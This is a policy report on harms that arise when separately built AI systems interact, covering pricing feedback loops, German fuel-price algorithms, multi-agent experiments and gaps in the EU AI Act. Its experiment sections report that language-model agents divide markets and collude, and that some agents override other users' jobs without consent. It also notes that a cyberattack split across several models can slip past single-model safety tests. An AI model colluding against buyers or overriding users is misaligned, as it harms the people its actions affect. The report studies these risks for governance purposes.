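# Why AI risk assessment rules leave harms between systems without an owner

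## What an interaction harm is and what it means to own a risk

AI risk assessment means finding out how an AI system could cause harm, both before and during its use. The European Union, several US states and the leading AI developers all have rules for it, and most of these rules require one company to assess one model, finished product or online service. This approach works better for harms that begin inside the thing being assessed than for harms that arise when several companies' products interact, with each working more or less as its maker intended.

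AI agents make such encounters more likely. An agent is a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act through tools such as a browser or a payment account, observe the result and repeat. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted firms and found that in mid-2026 few were deliberately building systems of connected agents. But these systems can also form without anyone designing them, for example when a company builds a customer-service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent to deal with it.

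### Harm that lies between systems

An interaction harm is harm that comes from how two or more systems act on each other. Testing each system alone may not reveal it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case from 2011, in which two simple pricing bots on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. Neither bot's rule contained that price, which resulted from the two rules interacting.

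Researchers often call this sort of thing emergent. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses the word for system behaviour that nobody can deduce from the behaviour of the individual components, and adds that good behaviour by the components need not produce good behaviour by the system. An interaction harm does not have to meet this definition. Anyone who knew both bots' pricing rules could have worked out the absurd price by hand. For regulation, it is enough that nobody who holds only one of the parts can work out the result, and this weaker condition is probably far more common.

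Some harms resemble interaction harms but have different remedies. A shopping agent that orders ten boxes when its user asked for one has a defect, which its maker can find by testing that agent. A fraudster who gets a chatbot to write scam letters is misusing one system, so safeguards on that system are the natural remedy. Many copies of one model can also fail in the same way. If a thousand clinics use a model that misreads the same kind of scan, a thousand patients may suffer, but the clinics' systems never interacted, and a good test of a single copy would have caught the error. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) classifies such failures as single-model risk, separate from multi-model risk, where several models fail in synchronised or connected ways. Multi-model risk is broader than interaction harm, since it includes models that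 fail together only because they learned from similar data.

Interaction harms are not always easy to separate from other harms. Suppose many copies of one trading model sell whenever the price falls, and their selling pushes the price down further. The copies all fail in the same way, but this is an interaction harm because the damage comes from their effect on each other. Misuse can also be hard to classify. Hammond and colleagues describe how someone could split a cyberattack into steps that different models carry out separately. Only one person has bad intent, but a safety test of any one model could miss it. In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) therefore treat a pass in single-agent tests as false assurance about what happens when agents interact.

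Hammond and colleagues sort the failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to fit their actions together, as when two drivers follow different countries' rules of the road. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have left some of them better off and none worse off, as when fishing fleets empty a lake. In collusion, agents cooperate in a way that nobody outside the group wants, as when sellers' algorithms keep prices high at the buyers' expense. Researchers suspect this has happened at German petrol stations.

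### A medicine shortage with three companies in it

An invented example shows how the harm can arise even when no part is broken. A rumour spreads that a common medicine is running short. Company A runs shopping agents for households, and these agents raise orders by 0.8% for each 1% rise in public alarm. Company B runs pricing agents for pharmacies, and these agents raise prices by 1.2% for each 1% rise in orders. Company C runs a news agent on a very large platform, the EU's term for an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The news agent's posts about the medicine's price raise alarm by 1.1% for each 1% rise in prices. All rises are percentages above the normal level.

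The rumour raises alarm to 10% above normal. Orders then rise to 8% above normal and prices to 9.6%, and once C's agent has reported the prices, alarm rises to 10.56%. Each round multiplies the disturbance by 0.8 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.056, so after *n* rounds alarm is 10% × 1.056ⁿ above normal. That is about 17% after ten rounds and, at one round an hour, would be about 37% after a day. The scare grows because the product is above 1. If A's figure were 0.7 instead of 0.8, the product would be 0.924, which is below 1, and the same shock would fade to about 4.5% after ten rounds.

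Real markets would not keep to fixed proportions for long, because shoppers would run out of money, a rival pharmacy would charge less, or the shelves would empty. These constraints limit how far the scare can grow, but they do not prevent its early growth, and the empty shelves are the harm itself.

Now let each company test its own product by raising the input 10% and recording the output.

| Company and system | Result of its own test | Present figure | Highest figure at which the scare fades, if the other two stay put |
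|---|---|---|---|
| A, shopping agents | Orders rise 8% | 0.8 | 0.757 |
| B, pricing agents | Prices rise 12% | 1.2 | 1.136 |
| C, news agent | Alarm rises 11% | 1.1 | 1.041 |

All three tests find a bounded response because nothing in a laboratory feeds the output back into the input. The last column shows that any of the three companies could stop the loop alone, with a change of about 5%. Yet it is hard to call any of the products defective. Households buy somewhat more of a medicine when they hear it may run out, pharmacies charge more when demand climbs, and news services report rising prices. A's agents even damp the signal they receive, so an inspector looking for the source of the amplification would probably clear A first.

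A also cannot choose a setting that will always be safe, because 0.7 is safe only while the others keep their settings. If B moves from 1.2 to 1.4, the product becomes 0.7 × 1.4 × 1.1 = 1.078 and the next scare grows, although A has changed nothing. Reid and colleagues write that failures of this kind "do not decompose across individual agents". In Hammond and colleagues' scheme, the feedback loop is a risk factor, one of several "destabilising dynamics", and the result fits their broad sense of conflict even though no agent is hostile to another.

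### What one company can test and see

The obvious remedy is to test the systems together, but this takes many tests, and testing them in pairs is not enough. With *n* systems there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten systems, 4,950 for a hundred and 499,500 for a thousand. In the medicine market, A and B together turn a 10% rise in alarm into a 9.6% rise in prices. B and C turn a 10% rise in orders into a 13.2% rise in alarm, and C and A turn a 10% rise in prices into an 8.8% rise in orders. Each pair's effect is bounded because the loop closes only when all three systems are present. A hundred systems make 161,700 groups of three, and updating one system makes the test results for 99 pairs and 4,851 of those groups out of date.

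In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief from the Mila institute in Quebec, Nugteren accepts that providers cannot test their agents against every possible partner. But Nugteren also argues that as agents from different firms meet more often, it becomes harder for any firm to claim that the risks of those meetings were unforeseeable.

A company can build stand-ins for the other systems to test against. Reid and colleagues list this as a fallback, less realistic than a joint test because the result depends on what the company assumes about how the others built and configured their agents. In the medicine example, if A guesses that B's figure is 1.1 when it is really 1.2, the product in A's simulation is 0.968, the scare fades, and A concludes in good faith that its agents are safe. To do better, A would need the true figure, but B's response to demand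 is presumably the core of its pricing strategy. Hammond and colleagues expect such commercial sensitivity to be a barrier to joint safety testing.

Once the systems are in use, the evidence is split across three sets of logs. A's logs show that alarm rose and orders followed, B's that orders rose and prices followed, and C's that prices rose and posts followed. Someone reading only one system's logs would see a correct response to outside news. Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap, where an organisation can fully observe its own agents but not the wider pattern in which they take part. They also describe a joint evaluation gap, where no single participant can evaluate the combined system.

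Prices are public, so an economist watching the market might well suspect a loop. But the economist could not establish from outside which systems are responding to which, or how strongly, and without those facts it is hard to say whose figure to change.

### Three duties, and who might hold them

Owning a risk means having any of three duties. A duty to identify requires someone to look for the risk, before a system goes into use or while it is in use. A duty to reduce requires someone to make the harm less likely or less severe. A duty to pay requires someone to compensate people after the damage is done. Politicians and companies often conflate these duties when they say a firm is "responsible" for its AI, but a law can impose any one of them without the others. A legal ceiling on daily price rises for medicines could break the loop even if nobody had discovered it, much as automatic trading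 halts stop a plunge in share prices before anyone has explained it. A statistical office, by contrast, might have a duty to track medicine scares but no power to slow them down.

The duty to pay is the one most likely to have an owner already. The EU's new directive on liability for defective products entered into force on 8 December 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable for damage, and it takes interactions between products into account. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*, the factors a court should weigh in deciding whether a product is defective include the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, "including by means of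 inter-connection". People can also still bring national claims based on contract or fault, according to the text from the Council of the European Union (2024).

A lawyer for a patient who fell ill for lack of the medicine could build on this. The lawyer would still have to show that one of the products was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that a shopping agent, a pricing agent and a news agent count as products in use together. A successful claim would work backwards from the damage and would not depend on anyone having looked for the loop beforehand, so someone could have to pay compensation even though nobody had a duty to look for the loop.

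A company that expects to pay damages will often look for harms inside its own product without being told to. This incentive is weaker when several companies each contribute a part, and Hammond and colleagues give two reasons. Liability often depends on a failure to take reasonable care, so perhaps neither the developer nor the user of an agent is liable if neither ought reasonably to have expected the harm. And even if the law settles who answers for each agent, it may be unclear how to divide the blame among them. Joint and several liability, under which the injured person can recover the whole sum from any one of those responsible, would help with the division and give each company a stronger motive to look, but it would not give A access to the logs of B and C. Under fault-based rules, a company may even have a motive not to look, since once it has found the loop it can no longer say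 that it had no reason to expect one.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* of September 2026 likewise lists liability and insurance as incentives, separately from its calls for evaluation, monitoring and reporting. The foundation holds that current risk management frameworks are not equipped to handle risks between different actors' systems. It also published the report by Hammond and colleagues, and Bieńkiewicz works there, so these sources should not be counted as independent evidence. Reid and colleagues, writing for a government, reach a similar view by a different method. They go through the controls for each type of failure, ask who could apply them, and find that some risks fall to no existing actor.

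The roles that a law recognises determine who could have a duty to look. Two roles in the EU AI Act matter throughout this report. A provider develops an AI system or model and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. One product can have one provider for the underlying model, another for the system built on it, and a deployer. In the medicine market, B is the provider of the pricing agents, the pharmacies are deployers, and B may have bought its model from a fourth company. A and C may have done the same, which would make three separate chains. Gardhouse, in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, considers it unsettled whether model providers bear any responsibility for risks that emerge only from interaction.

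If one organisation ran every agent in the loop, the problem would be much smaller, because that organisation could inspect and change the whole loop. The hard cases are cross-provider, meaning that different companies supply or run the systems and no company controls the others.

### Four questions for any set of rules

The answers to four questions determine whether a set of rules gives anyone the duty to look for interaction harms. The medicine market provides a test for each question.

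1. What is the unit of assessment, the thing that someone has to assess? If it is the shopping agent, an honest assessment finds an 8% response and ends there. The loop comes into view only if the unit is the market, or at least the three systems together. Research on financial crises has long worked at that level, and Hacker and colleagues criticise definitions of AI risk that rest on the capabilities of single models for ignoring it.

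2. Who must assess it? A sentence saying that developers, deployers and regulators should work together on such risks gives A, B and C nothing that any one of them can fail to do.

3. What can the assessor see? Someone with the whole market as the unit and only A's logs to read is left guessing at the figures of B and C, and a guess that is wrong by 0.1 can turn a growing scare into a fading one.

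4. Where does a finding go? Suppose an engineer at C notices that alarm and prices are chasing each other. C's managers can trim their own figure to 1.04, perhaps at some cost in traffic, or they can do nothing. If the cheapest fix lies with A, the finding has to reach A, or reach someone with the power to make A act.

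## Fuel pricing in Germany and experiments with AI agents

The medicine scare is fictional, but economists have documented something like it at German petrol stations, where drivers paid more once competing stations all used software to set their prices. Since August 2013, German stations have had to report every price change in real time to the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, a public body, so researchers can reconstruct what each station charged and when. Pricing software that learns from past sales became widely available to the stations in 2017.

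### Margins when one station adopts and when both do

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how the software affected margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices. No public list showed which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from pricing behaviour, a method Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in their summary of the study. The team tracked how many times a day each station changed its price, how fast it reacted to a competitor's change, and how strongly it responded to the crude oil price and to the local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week with the sharpest statistical break between earlier and later behaviour. Because a single break could have another cause, such as a new manager, they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two measures broke within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations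 qualified, and most of the breaks fell in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

Stations that buy such software may also differ from the rest in ways that affect margins, such as by being better run. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, and measured how margins changed with predicted adoption alone. They used brands because a brand may subsidise new technology for all its stations, and that decision depends little on any one station's manager.

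Margins rose only at stations that had a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only where every station had adopted algorithmic pricing. In a 2021 working paper of the same title, Assad, Clark and colleagues found that average margins and prices in two-station markets did not change when only one station adopted. When both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre and prices by 4 cents, which adds €2 to the price of 50 litres. The method and some of the figures changed between the working paper and the journal version.

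| | Journal version, as Clark and Ershov summarise it | Working paper, January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Habits checked for breaks | Four | Three |
| Stations counted as adopters | About 20% | About 30% |
| Average rise in margins after adoption | About 15% | About 9% |
| Rise where every station adopted | Almost 40%, in markets of two or three stations | About 38%, in markets of two |

Sources differ on the size of the effect in the last row. The Marketing Science Institute's notice of a talk by Ershov, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives 30%. Hammond and colleagues quote 28% from a 2020 draft, and a review, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), attributes the same 28% to the journal article. The size is uncertain, somewhere between 28% and 40%, but every version has the same pattern.

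A market where only one station has adopted the software is in effect a test of the software on its own. A supplier that tried its product at one station, while a person set prices at the station across the road, would have measured no change in margins. A test at both stations would have shown higher margins only if it ran long enough, since margins in the working paper began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted the software.

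### What the fuel data leave open

Assad and colleagues suspect that the programs learned not to compete. Once both stations had adopted them, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, while its response to price rises stayed the same. A station whose rival reacts this quickly wins few extra customers by cutting its price, so it has little reason to cut. Economists call the result tacit collusion, meaning that rivals keep prices high without agreeing to do so.

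High margins alone do not prove collusion. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, use a mathematical model to show that simple algorithms reacting to rivals' prices can raise prices even when every firm is competing. It is also unclear how programs could learn to collude so quickly. In a simulation by Calvano and colleagues, they needed about a million rounds to settle into collusion. German stations changed their prices about once an hour, and at that rate a million rounds would take 114 years, according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026). Commercial programs start with historical data, which presumably shortens the process, but their makers disclose little about how they work. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand.

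Whether this was collusion matters a great deal under competition law, but less for deciding who should have looked for the harm. Either way, drivers paid more because of how the stations' pricing programs responded to each other.

Inferring adoption from behaviour can also lead to errors. A brand that changed its pricing policy everywhere in mid-2017 would have shown similar behaviour without buying any software. But a brand that had decided to charge more would probably have done so at stations with no competitor as well, and margins there did not rise.

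Outsiders could not see which pricing program a station used, which is the most awkward gap in the data if the concern is harm between companies. Harrington (2024) notes that one supplier's software, from a2i Systems, spread widely in Germany, so neighbouring stations may often have run the same product. If they did, the supplier could have found the effect by testing two copies against each other for long enough. If the stations had different suppliers, each supplier would have needed the other's program to run that test. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of pricing software to find out whether the stations shared a supplier. Current prices cannot settle the question because German stations may now raise prices only once a day, at noon, under a rule that Rengier and Preetz (2026) discuss in *Tackling High Fuel Prices*.

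### Models from different companies in a simulated market

In experiments, researchers can choose which AI systems interact. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt reported in 2024 that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe on its own. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied a case without misuse, in which two language-model agents each ran a firm and tried to make a profit. Three of the six pairings used two copies of the same model. The other three paired OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok-4 Fast with one another.

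Both firms can make the same two products. Each round they decide how much of each to produce, and a product's price falls as total output rises. This experiment copies an earlier one in which the price was 100 minus half the total output. Each firm in the earlier experiment could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival's costs were reversed. The agents could see past prices and quantities and keep notes, but they could not talk to each other.

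Both firms earn more if they divide the two products between them. If each firm makes its best response to the other, it produces about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both prices then settle at about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, prices rise to 70 and each earns 1,800. Either firm could earn another 200 in the next round by returning to the product it gave up, so the arrangement lasts only as long as neither does.

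Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 to 4 by how much more the firms had specialised, and how much more concentrated sales of each product had become, than under ordinary competition. In 90 runs without any safeguard, the average score was 3.1, and half the runs reached the top score, "severe". Instructing each agent in writing not to collude or divide the market did not reliably improve results. An outside system that watched public market data and issued warnings, fines and suspensions cut severe cases to 5.6%. This result is weaker than it sounds because the system fined firms for much the same signs of market division that the score measures.

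The score can also rate a market as severely divided when prices are low. In the earlier experiment, firms often settled at roughly 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. By the formula above, this gives a price of 57.5, which is lower than under ordinary competition, but it would still be scored as severe because the firms are so specialised. The 50% therefore measures how often markets were divided, and some of those divisions may have cost buyers nothing. It also pools the same-model and mixed pairings, so it gives no separate rate for agents from different companies. Unlike the petrol data, though, the experiment covers known models from rival developers in the same market, and a safeguard applied to each agent separately did not reliably change the outcome.

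### The same prompts in different groups

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment that helps answer whether a more thorough test of each agent could have caught such failures. Groups of nine agents read the same record, and each agent chose where to send a request. A group could complete up to eight jobs if its members spread their requests sensibly. The researchers put a number in each agent's prompt. In one condition, all nine members of a group received the same number, and in the other they received different ones.

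The 24 groups in each condition received the same set of prompts overall, and only the way agents were grouped differed. For a model called Sol, the agents' total choices were also nearly the same, with 160 of 216 requests going to the option labelled A when agents in a group shared a number and 158 when they did not. But groups with a shared number completed an average of 5.12 jobs, compared with 7.25 for groups with different numbers. Nine of the groups with different numbers finished all eight jobs, while none of the groups with a shared number did. This is probably because agents with identical prompts tend to make identical choices, and so crowd onto the same option.

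Testing these agents one at a time would have involved the same prompts in both conditions and produced nearly the same answers. Good and bad groups differed only in which agents were grouped together. The effect depends on the model, however. Gemini behaved much like Sol, but Haiku's agents chose A whatever their number was. A group leaving three jobs undone in a simulation is also very different from a patient going without medicine.

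### One agent for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested situations closer to ordinary use. It compared one agent serving all users with a team in which each user had their own agent. The 77 scenarios covered four settings, and in each the users wanted more of something than was available. Researchers shared one overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Programmers needed their code merged before a release deadline. Urgent patients called a clinic whose calendar was full, and groups of people shared a food order or a travel booking. Paliskara and colleagues chose requests that current models can handle individually, so that a poor result would point to poor coordination rather than a lack of skill. They used up to five models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, and ran most scenarios 20 times for each arrangement.

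The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 first, then Claude Sonnet 5. The clinic row shows the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the patient they displaced. The other rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible.

| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per user, with messaging |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% and 32% | 30% and 12% |
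| Code merging | 92% and 93% | 81% and 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% and 74.2% | 70.5% and 65.3% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

The reasons varied. With the token budget, agents stopped taking part as teams grew. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents did something, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, the user's request was sent to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of completed runs, but that agent had seen it by the time it ordered in only 47% to 67%. When the request was sent but not seen, it had either arrived too late or was still unread.

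The remedies varied too. When the researchers reran Opus 5's failed bookings without changing anything, 45.5% succeeded. The success rate was about the same, 47.4%, when only one lead agent could check out, but it was 73.1% when the platform blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the token budget, by contrast, adding a lead agent helped at every team size. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's team to 95.3%, above the single agent. Fixing such a team requires knowing how it fails and having access to the right component. The check for unread messages, for example, is in the booking platform, which none of the users' agents controls.

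A good group score can also hide harm to individual users. Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times a run, while agents running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

The single agent has the advantage of seeing every request, which it would rarely have in practice. In the clinic, when each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, the gap shrank to a few points for three of the five models. The researchers also built scarcity into every scenario, so the percentages don't measure how often real bookings go wrong. The agents in each team served different users but ran on the same model, so the results cover interactions between different users' agents but not between different companies' models.

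Cost makes this work hard to repeat. The public version of the test has 74 scenarios, and running each once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens. A company that wanted to test its agent against several rivals' models, and again after each update, would have to pay for many such runs.

### Diffusion of responsibility inside a team

The problem can arise without competing users. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave all the agents one task and one employer. A single agent, or a team of a manager and eight programmers running on the same Claude model, had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average.

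No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the other 73 were discharged at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose which goal to give up, and teams sacrificed patient care more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

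In a second task, a news recommender had to balance misinformation against views. Mythos Preview's gap was 3 points, and the other four models' gaps were 12 to 17. So how a model behaves alone is a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave, and even a good team result on one task may not carry over to another.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. Agents in teams kept to their own modules. They were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed sick patients, and less likely to fix it when they did notice. Averaged over the models, the single agent outperformed the team by 24 points. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points. On the news task, diffusion of responsibility consistently accounted for part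 of the gap in only one model. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours and had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its labels even though it had to quote evidence from the transcripts.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. Combining the lead with a written safety specification from the manager worked most reliably. In a third set of tests, on consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead had a similar effect with Opus 4.1, though most of the newer models had smaller gaps to close.

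This is probably the most encouraging of the experiments, but the remedy requires someone with authority over every agent, which cross-provider systems lack. Whoever runs all nine agents can appoint a lead and let it edit everything, but no one in the medicine market can appoint an agent with the power to change the products of A, B and C. The study also covers only Claude models working towards shared goals, and it treats the single agent's choice as the right one, although the team's cheaper program came closer to meeting the other goal the team was given.

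### How common such harms are in use

Nobody has a reliable count of harms between AI systems. The German petrol stations and the 2010 flash crash in US shares are evidence from real markets, but how often harm occurs in one market doesn't establish how often it occurs in others. The agent experiments show what can happen under conditions that researchers arranged. Paliskara and colleagues mention two serious incidents from 2026 outside such experiments, one at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one in which a swarm of agents took over a public wiki. But the agents in these incidents shared a goal, so the incidents are poor examples of separate companies' products causing harm when they interact.

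The conditions for such collisions are becoming more common. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, will write over 20% of public changes on the code-sharing site GitHub by the end of 2026. When different people's agents work on shared code, they queue for the same machines. But Reid and colleagues found few firms deliberately connecting agents in mid-2026, so a low number of collisions so far would not be surprising.

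Low numbers would not be very reassuring either. Suppose that harm appears only when both sellers in a market adopt the software, as in the fuel study, and that adopters are spread at random. Both sellers then have the software in 4% of two-seller markets at 20% adoption, 25% at 50% adoption, and 64% at 80% adoption. The number of exposed markets grows sixteenfold when adoption quadruples from 20% to 80%. Real adopters cluster by brand, so the actual figures will differ, but an early survey could easily miss a problem that later becomes common.

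Such a survey would also need data that few markets produce. The economists could study German petrol stations only because the law made every station report its prices, and even then they had to infer which stations used the software. Most companies that deploy AI agents publish nothing comparable. More disclosure also has a drawback. Clark and Ershov point out that the public price feed gives the pricing programs data to train on and a perfect view of their rivals' prices.

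## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act requires providers of some AI systems to look for risks before selling them and to keep looking afterwards, and several of its clauses mention other AI systems. If any current law makes someone responsible for finding interaction harms, this one is a likely candidate. But the duties cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk, and no company has to meet them yet.

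The EU postponed the start dates through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI in the regulated products under Annex I begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late technical standards and slow national preparation as reasons for changing the Act. By October 2026 only the standard on quality management had been published, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The standard on risk management is still missing. Authorities presume that a provider who follows a published standard complies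 with the law, so the risk management standard will probably determine in practice how far providers look beyond their own systems.

### How a system becomes high-risk

A system's class depends mainly on its intended purpose, which is the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked, shows two ways a system can be classed as high-risk.

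Annex I lists EU product safety laws. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) gives the example of software that tunes the flame in a household gas appliance. The provider may sell the software to save energy, but its failure could cause a fire or a build-up of carbon monoxide. The Omnibus narrowed what counts as a safety component by excluding systems used only for convenience, efficiency or automation, unless their failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The exception for dangerous failures does little to cover interaction harms, which can occur without a malfunction.

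Annex III lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, policing, critical infrastructure and access to essential services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat this list as exhaustive. The Commission can add uses itself, but only within the eight areas and only if they pose at least as much risk as those already listed. It must consider factors such as how autonomously a system acts and how many people it could affect, but the criteria do not include a system's effect on other systems. A provider can claim an exemption for a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless the system profiles people.

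### What a provider must look for

Article 9 contains the main duty to identify. The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, in four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when deployers use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse.
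3. Evaluate any other risks that show up in data collected once the system is on the market.
4. Adopt measures against the risks from step 1.

Two hypothetical systems, both covered by Annex III, illustrate this. A benefits office uses one company's system to check whether claimants are still eligible, and the system pauses payments when someone's bank records look unusual. A bank uses another company's system to score borrowers, and the score falls when a customer's income stops. When the office pauses a claimant's payments for a routine check, the claimant's score falls and the bank withdraws their overdraft. Bills then go unpaid, which makes the claimant's bank records look more unusual, and the pause becomes a suspension even though each system responded defensibly to the records it received.

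The Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, in Article 3(13), covers use outside the intended purpose that may result from human behaviour or from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". A provider therefore has to consider more than the ways people might abuse its product. If another company's agent started sending the benefits system a kind of application that it was never built to handle, the provider should have considered that. But the office and the bank are both using their systems as intended, so the loop between them is not misuse under Article 3(13). It comes under step 1 instead. Step 1 does not mention other systems, but it covers every reasonably foreseeable risk of intended use, and a provider that sells a system to read bank records would struggle to argue that banks are not part of its context.

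Step 4 requires measures only against risks identified in step 1. A provider's lawyer might argue that the provider must therefore evaluate interaction-driven misuse but need not act on it. A later paragraph of the same article weakens that argument because it refers to reducing the risks "identified and evaluated" under all the steps.

### The clauses on robustness, documentation and monitoring

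Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that come from interaction with people or other systems. This helps keep a system working when something goes wrong around it, but covers much less of the system's effects on everything else. In the benefits case, neither system receives an error, because the payments really have stopped and the bills really are unpaid. Gardhouse also finds the Act's version of robustness narrow because it focuses on technical redundancy, such as backups, while an agent may break down only after long interaction with the world.

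The same paragraph does require providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs return as inputs. This rule could well apply if the benefits system kept learning from the bank records of people whose payments it had paused, even though the loop passes through another company's product. It would not apply to systems that stop learning before release, or to loops that amplify an unbiased response.

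Annex IV requires the provider's technical file to describe how the system interacts, or can interact, with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. The file must also cover foreseeable unintended outcomes. An authority that compared the benefits system's file with the credit scorer's might quickly spot the loop. But the Annex does not require anyone to compare them, and neither provider has a right to see the other's file.

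Article 72(2) comes closest to a duty to look for interaction harms. Providers must collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform over their lifetime, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. This duty applies whoever the other system belongs to, even if nothing has gone wrong. The provider of the benefits system would find it hard to argue that interaction with credit scoring is irrelevant.

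The weakness is in the evidence the provider reviews. Elsewhere the Act defines post-market monitoring as the provider's review of experience with the systems it places on the market itself, and performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. Article 72 does not require the bank and its supplier to give the benefits provider their data. The provider might notice that people whose payments it pauses seldom recover, but never learn that a falling credit score is the reason. Nugteren makes the broader point that each provider analyses only its own system's encounters, and that there is no mechanism for sharing findings when the harm spans several systems.

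### How the duties narrow to one system

Article 9(3) limits the whole risk management duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the design of its own system or by supplying adequate technical information. Interaction harms can still fall within this limit. The benefits provider could set its system to disregard unpaid bills that follow one of its own pauses, and any of the three companies in the medicine market could make its own system respond less strongly, so both risks stay within Article 9.

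The limit excludes harms that can only practically be fixed in someone else's product. The best fix for the failed group bookings, for instance, was in the booking platform. The larger problem is that a provider often can't tell whether a harm is of this kind until it knows how the loop works. Without that knowledge, it may conclude in good faith that the problem lies outside its design and therefore outside its duty. Supplying technical information doesn't solve this, because the information goes to deployers of the provider's own system, not to the companies whose products that system will interact with.

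Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The provider must also have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a system, tool or component for its high-risk system, specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. This addresses the problem of seeing inside another company's product, but only when that company is a supplier. The company that built the benefits system's underlying model would have to help the benefits provider, but the bank's supplier would not, because it sells that provider nothing and may never have been in contact with it.

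The rules on change have the same focus. Under the Act, a substantial modification is a change to the AI system itself that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the bank's supplier makes its credit score twice as sensitive to lost income, the benefits system becomes more harmful even though it has not changed. Article 9 still requires the benefits system's provider to keep its risk analysis up to date, but the provider can account for the change to the credit score only if it finds out about it. According to the European Commission, systems already in use before the cut-off date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

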